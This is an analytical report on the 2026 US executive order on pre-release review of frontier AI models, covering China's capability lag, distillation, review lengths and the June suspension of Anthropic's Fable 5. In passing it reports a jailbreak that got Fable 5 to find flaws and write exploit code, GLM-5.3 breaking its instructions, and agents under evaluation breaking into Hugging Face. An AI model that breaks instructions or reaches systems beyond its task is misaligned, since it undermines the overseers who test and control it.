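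The delay's effect on the field is probably tiny. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will push back the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this figure. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and its rivals can still train their own models.

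Amodei has also proposed a rule that could slow the whole field more. Under it, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland compares the likely effects:

| Delay | Estimated effect (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, every time | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
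| 60–90-day wait, every time | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 3.5–5 months later |

The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week pretraining delay because the wait applies to every new model, while the delay happens once. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reaches a similar result for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), estimating that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. But the paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so this isn't independent confirmation. All these estimates concern AI systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can test them in advance.

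Still, a rule that delays every developer by six weeks can cost society much more than a voluntary delay of the same length by one developer. A developer that waits alone may lose a lot of business, but its customers can buy a similar model elsewhere. If a rule makes every developer wait, none of them falls behind its domestic rivals, but customers have nowhere else to go.

A voluntary delay by one company also has a smaller safety benefit than an industry-wide delay, because a competitor can still release an equally capable model on schedule. Neither opponents nor supporters of regulation can fairly treat a pause at one company as having the full costs or benefits of an industry-wide delay.

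### Can clear rules help innovation?

Rules can also encourage innovation. For example, a recognised safety test could bring customers to developers of AI security tools by reassuring banks that are waiting to learn what examiners expect before they buy.

Medical devices provide some evidence for this. Economists who compared the EU's device rules with stricter American ones estimated that more testing before sale could increase the total benefit from devices in the EU by 20 percent. With no test results, buyers would find new devices so risky that the market would collapse. This is consistent with Rogers's findings because too little testing can scare off buyers, too much can keep good products off the market, and the best amount differs by product.

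Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that uncertainty about rules does more consistent damage than the rules themselves. They cite research finding that the first device of a new kind spent about a third longer in the U.S. approval process than later ones. The delays shrank when regulators published objective guidance. Other studies link uncertainty about regulation to lower research spending and fewer patents.

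A clear rule is not always better than an unclear one. A total ban on new models, for example, would be clear but could hinder innovation more than a vague, milder rule. The GDPR evidence also counts somewhat against the argument for clarity, since venture investment fell more after the law took effect than during the two-year wait beforehand. Still, if two rules are equally strict, the more predictable one should hinder innovation less.

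Regulation can also change how companies spend money. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies manage AI risks, found that staff often cite current or expected rules to win funding for this work. This is good evidence that rules increase spending on safety, but not that they increase innovation overall, because the money may come from other research.

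A review of frontier AI would probably hinder innovation least if it had a fixed deadline, published tests and early access for defenders. The current arrangements are voluntary, which keeps the formal burden low, but developers can't be sure what will happen if they decline. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen criticize the December 2025 order against state AI laws for creating similar uncertainty. The administration presented the order as a way to free companies from burdensome rules, but companies won't know which state laws they have to follow until the courts decide which ones survive.

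## Would U.S. rules help China catch up?

A rule that slows every American developer could help the foreign developers it does not cover. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made this argument in June 2026, after the government forced Anthropic to suspend two models and asked OpenAI to delay a third. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Sacks recalled Trump describing AI as a global race that America would win by being "pro-innovation", and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Trump signed an executive order on frontier models that month, after postponing it over the same worry.

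The case for this strategy is that American companies lead because they keep overtaking one another. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that this competition has driven much of AI's rapid progress. A government limit on the pace of AI development would weaken competitive pressure in the United States but not in China.

The argument works only if Chinese developers are close behind, U.S. rules slow American developers by a meaningful amount, Chinese developers escape a similar delay, and losing the lead would harm security or markets. Chinese developers are fairly close behind, but it is much less clear that a short review before release would slow American developers enough to matter.

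### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Estimates of China's lag are most useful in months, because they can then be compared with the length of a review. The federal testing centre, then called CAISI, estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading U.S. models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer model, from a Beijing company, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

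Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. But every leading model now gets nearly full marks on many tests. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview show how much the choice of test matters.

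| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition maths (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

PortBench is probably a better guide to general ability than the maths scores, because CAISI keeps it private and developers cannot train their models on it. The maths scores alone would suggest that China had caught up.

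The gap seems to have widened since the summer. On 8 December, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best one, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was only 4 points. The January and December gaps are not quite comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, which are harder for Chinese models. However, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, which seems to be mainly due to new American releases.

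### Had China caught up in hacking?

Axios also reported in June that two security evaluations showed Chinese systems had "already caught up" with the best U.S. models on cybersecurity. The evaluations came from the software companies Graphistry and Semgrep (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Both tested GLM-5.2, and neither result supports such a broad claim.

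Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tests how well AI models find one type of flaw, in which a web application shows users other people's data because it never checks their permissions. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 37 or 28 percent depending on the model behind it. The set-up made more difference than the model in these tests, with GPT-5.5 scoring 20 percent in a standard set-up and 61 percent in Semgrep's own, which points the model to the relevant parts of the code. Semgrep warned that it had run one task once, on one dataset, and that readers should not conclude that open-weight models had caught up.

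eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of the 59 challenges in Graphistry's test of investigating security incidents, as many as some set-ups with closed models, while Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's own tools. Finding flaws and investigating incidents are useful skills, but the main worry about Mythos was its ability to build exploits. GLM-5.2 was far behind when CAISI tested that ability. Its overall cyber ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

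The next Chinese model to attract attention, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also trailed the best U.S. models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 gained full control of its target in none of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best U.S. models did so in an average of 20. K3 did finish The Last Ones, the simulated network from AISI's April tests, in one of ten attempts.

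Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which followed in August, came much closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report for Anthropic that it can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls its level comparable to Mythos Preview's, but relies on tests by Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter controls on China. CAISI found, more modestly, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete multistage attacks but break its instructions in other tests.

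If Anthropic is right, a Chinese developer needed four to five months to match April's best American model at building exploits. This is consistent with UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates that open models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. This does not mean China has caught up, since OpenAI's Astra models were breaking into much harder networks by November.

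### Who would a review slow down?

A review before release delays customers' access to a model. It delays development of the next model much less, because the developer can use the finished one for research and keep training its successor during the review. American customers could therefore wait longer for new models while American developers stayed just as far ahead of China in what they can build.

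The wait would still cost developers money they could have spent on computing. Losing $555 million in sales would cost Anthropic about 3 percent of its third-quarter revenue. Nervous investors might be a bigger problem. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the June interventions were "hugely bearish" for AI companies. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but said it was hard to build with "a moving target".

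The longest interruption in June was fairly short, at 19 days. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

No U.S. agency can make a Chinese company delay a model's release, although some do so voluntarily. Z.ai said on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Axios, 2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

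The United States has three leading frontier AI developers, while China has dozens of strong ones that take turns in the lead, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). A U.S. rule could delay all the leading American developers, but if one Chinese developer paused, another might take its place.

Chinese developers face other obstacles, some of which the U.S. government created. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that they may end up as much as nine months behind, and lists export controls and a crackdown on copying American models among the causes. A shortage of chips slows the training of every new model, so it could easily delay a Chinese developer longer than a 30-day review delays an American one.

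### What 30 days does to a lead

Suppose an American developer releases a model every three months and a Chinese developer matches each one after a fixed lag. The U.S. government then introduces a 30-day review, which does not slow the Chinese developer.

| Lead without a review | Lead after a single review | Lead after four reviews, if the next model is never late | Lead after four reviews, if each one also delays the next model |
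|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (90 days) | 60 days | 60 days | None: 30 days behind |
| 6 months (180 days) | 150 days | 150 days | 60 days |
| 12 months (360 days) | 330 days | 330 days | 240 days |

A single 30-day review uses up a third of a three-month lead but only a twelfth of a twelve-month lead. If the next model arrives on time and skips the review, the full lead returns. If every model is reviewed but development continues during the reviews, each release is 30 days late, and the lead stays 30 days shorter without shrinking further.

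The delays add up only if the developer cannot make progress on its next model until each review ends. In that case, four reviews in a year would delay it by 120 days, turning a three-month lead into a one-month deficit. A review of public release should have little or no such effect. A ban on using the new model inside the company would come closer to halting that progress, because developers increasingly rely on their newest models to build the next ones.

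The 30-day figure may also be too high, because a review can overlap with the developer's own tests. If each review added only nine days, four reviews would add only 36 days in total, even if each delayed the next model. And if the Chinese developer learns by copying the American model's answers, it cannot start until that model is public, so the review would delay the Chinese developer too.

### Losing a lead through theft

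This copying, known as distillation, means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors of distilling Claude without permission.

In a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic alleged that people linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI lab, had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company. The exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day, but only 26 a day per account, so any one account could have passed for a busy customer. Anthropic had earlier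 accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting a combined 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware.

The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company gains if Washington acts against its competitors. But the House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest American models' output. This makes the general pattern credible, though it doesn't prove the case against Alibaba. Anthropic argues that recent Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on this copying, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many months it saves.

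Distillation probably transfers some skills better than others, because it copies the outputs that users can get from a model. Claude's public safeguards block much of the work of building exploits, which could be one reason Kimi K3 was so weak at building them. The Decoder also suggests distillation as an explanation.

Some rules could protect the U.S. lead, though Sacks considers only how regulation slows developers. Current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Fortune, 2026). A rule could require developers to check who is behind large numbers of accounts, or to guard their model weights better. Better security for weights matters more, because a thief who has the weights has the model itself and does not need to imitate it. If a developer with a six-month lead had its weights stolen on release day, it would lose as much time as it would from six consecutive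 30-day delays.

An unsafe release can also waste time. The government restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around the safeguards that stopped the model from searching for software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow. Still, customers went without the model for 19 days, and a test that caught the problem before launch might have taken less time.

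### What would a smaller lead cost?

A slight lead in performance may matter less to customers than a low price. The House committees investigated why companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and found that the main reasons were cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. They also concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want. Delaying an expensive closed model by 30 days would do little to change this. A rule that discouraged American companies from publishing open-weight models could do much more damage, because it would leave that market to China.

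China's price advantage may already be shrinking. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, while Z.ai's weaker GLM-5.4 costs $5.08. Businesses that have built products around a Chinese model may still be slow to switch.

For national security, much depends on who has the strongest model, and public release dates are a poor measure of that. With pre-release access, U.S. agencies can study a model before the public can use it. They would lose this advantage if the rules slowed development itself or if developers stopped cooperating.

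Criminals do not need a model from the leading country either. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to press reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### What a U.S. rule can still gain

A U.S. release rule cannot stop an attacker from downloading a foreign model. CAISI can test such a model, but it cannot delay the release or recall the copies. OpenAI can ban a ChatGPT user who plans an attack, but nobody monitors a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server.

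The safeguards don't help much. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and the House committees say anyone can remove them with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. These models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, versus about $85 with the older Claude models in its comparison.

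A rule can give defenders time before such a model arrives. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders on 7 April. If Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on schedule, those defenders had 143 days before anyone could download a model with similar capabilities. Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time. The head start helped less than this number suggests, because maintainers could not keep up with the fixes and most small banks had no access to Mythos Preview.

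The lag of Chinese open models behind U.S. models also limits how long delaying a U.S. release can be useful. If an equivalent Chinese open model appears after five months, a 30-day hold on public release can give trusted defenders extra time to fix the most dangerous flaws. With a 12-month hold, attackers would have the open model for the last seven months, while most American banks would still be waiting for the closed U.S. model.

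## What did the June 2026 executive order settle?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the government up to 30 days to examine a new model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The length of this review was one of the main disputes behind the order. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers can decline to take part, and the order leaves open what should happen if a test goes badly.

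### How 90 days became 30

The White House sent companies a draft of the order on 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to trusted partners. Trump planned to sign the order two days later with technology executives beside him, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Some of the executives were already flying to Washington, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call*.

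David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary scheme could later become mandatory. Trump told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also relays a report that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies, so the policy dispute may not fully explain what derailed the order.

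OpenAI reportedly supported the order, but other companies argued that 90 days would slow their product releases. The Western Journal's *Trump Signs Modified AI Executive Order Behind Closed Doors* reports that companies had asked for a limit of 14 days. One industry source told Axios they worried that a long period of U.S. access might stop a developer from sharing its model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

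A group inside the administration that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the risks seriously and wanted Trump to sign. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative allies had urged him to go further and make testing of the most advanced models mandatory.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was worth signing, though they accept that a 90-day window has a real drawback and that helping to choose trusted partners would let officials favor some companies over others. Without it, they argue, the government would keep getting access to models through private arrangements whose terms varied from case to case.

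Senior aides eventually persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He approved a revised version on the night of 1 June and signed it the next day without a ceremony. The leaked draft and the signed text in the Federal Register are almost identical. The only substantive change in the part about frontier models is from 90 days to 30. The promise not to create a licensing scheme was already in the draft, so it evidently had not reassured Sacks. He had some reason to doubt it, because a later president or Congress could still create one.

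### How Section 3 works

Section 3 is the part of the order that deals with the release of new models. It has four steps:

1. **The benchmark.** Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold above which it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. **The decision.** The NSA director decides whether a model is above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
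3. **Pre-release access.** The developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who gets the model early, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", though many summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, describe them as the 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January, about two months before public release rather than 30 days.

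A developer that gave the government only two days would still comply with the order. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the trusted-partner stage, so the public might get the model a day or six months after the partners do.

This timing has a drawback for defenders, who get the model only after the government does. A bank in the trusted group could wait up to 30 days for a model it needs to find flaws in its own software. The government could avoid most of this wait by testing the model while the partners start work, and the order does not prevent a developer from proposing that.

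### What the disclaimer covers

In Section 3(c) of the order, Trump disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The White House also posted that it was not overseeing AI models at all, because oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

The disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, and ten days after Trump signed the order, it used them to make Anthropic suspend two models. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. A developer that hands over its model on time and passes every test therefore has no guarantee that the government will let it go ahead.

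Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer cannot opt out of the benchmark. It can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, but the NSA does not seem to need permission to test one already on sale.

The order's biggest gap is that even if the NSA finds that a model can break into most banks, it has no power under the order to delay the release, and the developer has no duty to fix anything. The Congressional Research Service adds that the agencies have to pay for the work out of existing budgets, and that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short.

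### The August framework

Officials had until 1 August to turn Section 3 into a working arrangement. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, but would not describe the result. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already read a draft and suggested changes in late July, according to Fortune (2026). The next day officials briefed a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

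Outsiders know about the framework from leaks, mainly to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. The people who described it said that neither the capabilities nor the risk was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

Officials asked for models as close as possible to their release versions. This makes the tests more informative, since a developer can change a model's abilities and safeguards substantially in its last months of work. But a serious problem will then probably be found just before launch, when fixing it is most disruptive.

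The 30-day review could burden developers much more than its length suggests. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to include the developer's own staff. If that is right, a review would slow development as well as release, and the delays from several reviews could add up.

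One security argument for such a limit is that an unreleased model can also do harm, which a review covering only releases would miss. In August, OpenAI researchers described how AI agents evaluating an unreleased model had ended up breaking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### The gap for open-weight models

The framework leaves out open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them once they are public. This gap is odd because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

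Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August briefing they were considering an extension to open-weight models. The administration does not seem to have announced a decision since. An extension would reach American developers but not the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

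Companies that work with open weights have mixed feelings about the exemption. It spares them a review, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", as a bank's compliance department might well do.

### Does the secrecy protect security?

Trump's order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News.

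The benchmark should stay secret because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to score just below the threshold, and some tasks may reveal flaws or methods that the NSA wants to keep to itself. These reasons hardly apply to the rules of the review, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing which official makes the decision, whether a developer can contest it, or how a bank applies to become a trusted partner.

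A coalition of 28 groups made much the same distinction in a 9 September letter to Trump, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The groups accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts of the framework, but asked for the release of its standards, structure and operational details. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, which rarely agree on regulation.

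Publishing the list of trusted partners is harder to justify, because it would reveal to thieves which companies hold an unreleased model. But Anthropic named its launch partners for Mythos in April, so at least one developer thought the risk was acceptable.

Secrecy also hinders innovation. A startup that has not read the rules cannot plan a launch around them, and Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies outside the briefings will not volunteer because they know too little. The three developers that commented on the draft do not face this problem. Stan (2026) makes this disparity the main objection in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and it is a good objection even if nobody in the White House intended to favour large companies.

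In Section 2 of the order, Trump told CISA to help community banks get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But community banks, too, have no published criteria for judging whether they could be trusted partners.

The results, like the rules, may be hard for the public to see. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implement the order. If the benchmark, rules and findings are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the review catches dangerous models or treats companies equally. Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed a federal law on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work so that it "can be seen and questioned".

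### The pact of 29 September

The White House's next step was a public promise by six companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September, which centres on independent audits and internal controls. Microsoft, which had been at the August briefing, did not sign. The title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the commitment has little legal force. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that there are no penalties and that the companies police themselves.

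The pact had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

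These are mostly deadlines for starting work. The companies have set no date for finishing an audit, so an auditor hired in December could take two years to report without breaking the pact. The pact also doesn't seem to require a company to delay a model that fails.

The pact does cover a danger that Section 3 leaves out, which is what a model might do by itself. The order's benchmark measures only what a model could do for an attacker. The White House said the pact's controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a reasonable promise after a summer in which several companies' models broke into real systems during tests.

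### Can a voluntary review bind anyone?

A company can legally ignore both the framework and the pact. But the largest developers may find it hard to refuse, because the government buys AI services and can use export controls against them, as it did against Anthropic. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

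Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, goes further, describing the arrangement as a system of soft compliance in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk (reported in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Both consider the word "voluntary" misleading, though Thierer's concern is the burden on companies.

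They are probably right about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The pressure is much weaker on a company that publishes open-weight models, sells nothing to the government or is based abroad. Even a large developer could comply minimally by giving the government a few days with the model instead of 30. No developer seems to have refused publicly, so nobody knows what the consequences of refusing would be.

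Informal pressure can also be worse for companies than a law. Under a statute, a developer would know what it had to do and when it had finished, and it could go to court if an agency asked for more. Developers now have neither protection. Before the August briefing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to the White House asking what criteria it used to evaluate models, and complained about its shifting instructions to companies. But officials can change the present arrangement within weeks as models improve, which Congress could not do with a law.

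### What can a test find in 30 days?

A month is long enough to measure much of what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra's runs through Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, typically took less than two days each. Twelve such runs would take about three weeks one after another, but an evaluator with enough computers could run them in parallel in a few days and have most of the month left for other tests.

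Safeguards are much harder to test, because the evaluator has to find a weakness that may be rare. Suppose a team of testers would need 60 days on average to find one particular way around a model's safeguards, with the same chance of finding it on each day of searching. Suppose also, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic, that a new model would add $18.5 million a day to sales, and that the developer would spend 21 days on its own tests anyway. The three lengths the White House and the companies discussed in May then compare as follows.

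| Length of review | Chance of finding the weakness | Extra delay to release | Sales postponed or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21% | None | None |
| 30 days | 39% | 9 days | $167 million |
| 90 days | 78% | 69 days | $1.3 billion |

Lengthening the review from 14 days to 30 costs about $9 million in sales for each percentage point it adds to the chance of finding the weakness. Lengthening it from 30 days to 90 costs about $29 million per point. Trump's compromise looks fairly sensible on these numbers, but they are only illustrative. If a team would need a year on average to find the weakness, even a 90-day review would miss it 78 percent of the time.

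Three teams that work for 30 days without duplicating each other's efforts have the same 78 percent chance as one team that works for 90. Evaluators are scarce, but shorter reviews would let the same staff put more teams on each model. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under examination at once with 90-day reviews and about two with 30-day reviews, so staff who could put one team on each model in the longer reviews could put three on each in the shorter ones. Shortening the review might therefore have reduced safety only slightly, provided that the government has enough skilled testers.

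No government team can match the number of people who try out a model once it is public. If one team would take 60 days on average to find a weakness, a hundred equally good teams would find it in less than a day on average. That may be why the problem with Anthropic's Fable 5 surfaced within three days of its launch.

A 30-day test also does not fix vulnerable software. If the test shows that a model can find serious flaws in the software that banks share, patching them will still take a long time. Officials who learn this on the last day of a review can only ask the developer to wait, and no rule sets how long the wait should last.

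## What happened when the government held models back?

In June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government persuaded OpenAI to delay the public release of its three GPT-5.6 models and give them to a few companies first. The August framework did not exist yet, so neither company had written rules to follow.

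### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still find nothing dangerous.

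The administration already distrusted Anthropic. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court, and officials were unhappy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

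Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify software flaws it should have refused to look for and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

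Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models.

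On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 U.S. companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

### Conflicting accounts of the shutdown

According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable.

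People close to Anthropic say the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no earlier warning and no details of the threat. They also say Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody had objected. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the U.S. government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

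Publicly, Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks and that it does not share the details. People familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that it had informed Anthropic promptly and that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every developer's frontier models. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that some analysts were suspicious of Amazon's motives because it also sells models that compete with Anthropic's. But Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and there is no good evidence that Jassy wanted a ban.

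Anthropic's account of the danger has better support than the government's. Anthropic later found that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration attack, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Anthropic chose which models to test and gave Moussouris the report, so neither piece of evidence is fully independent. Still, the government has not published any evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers a new capability.

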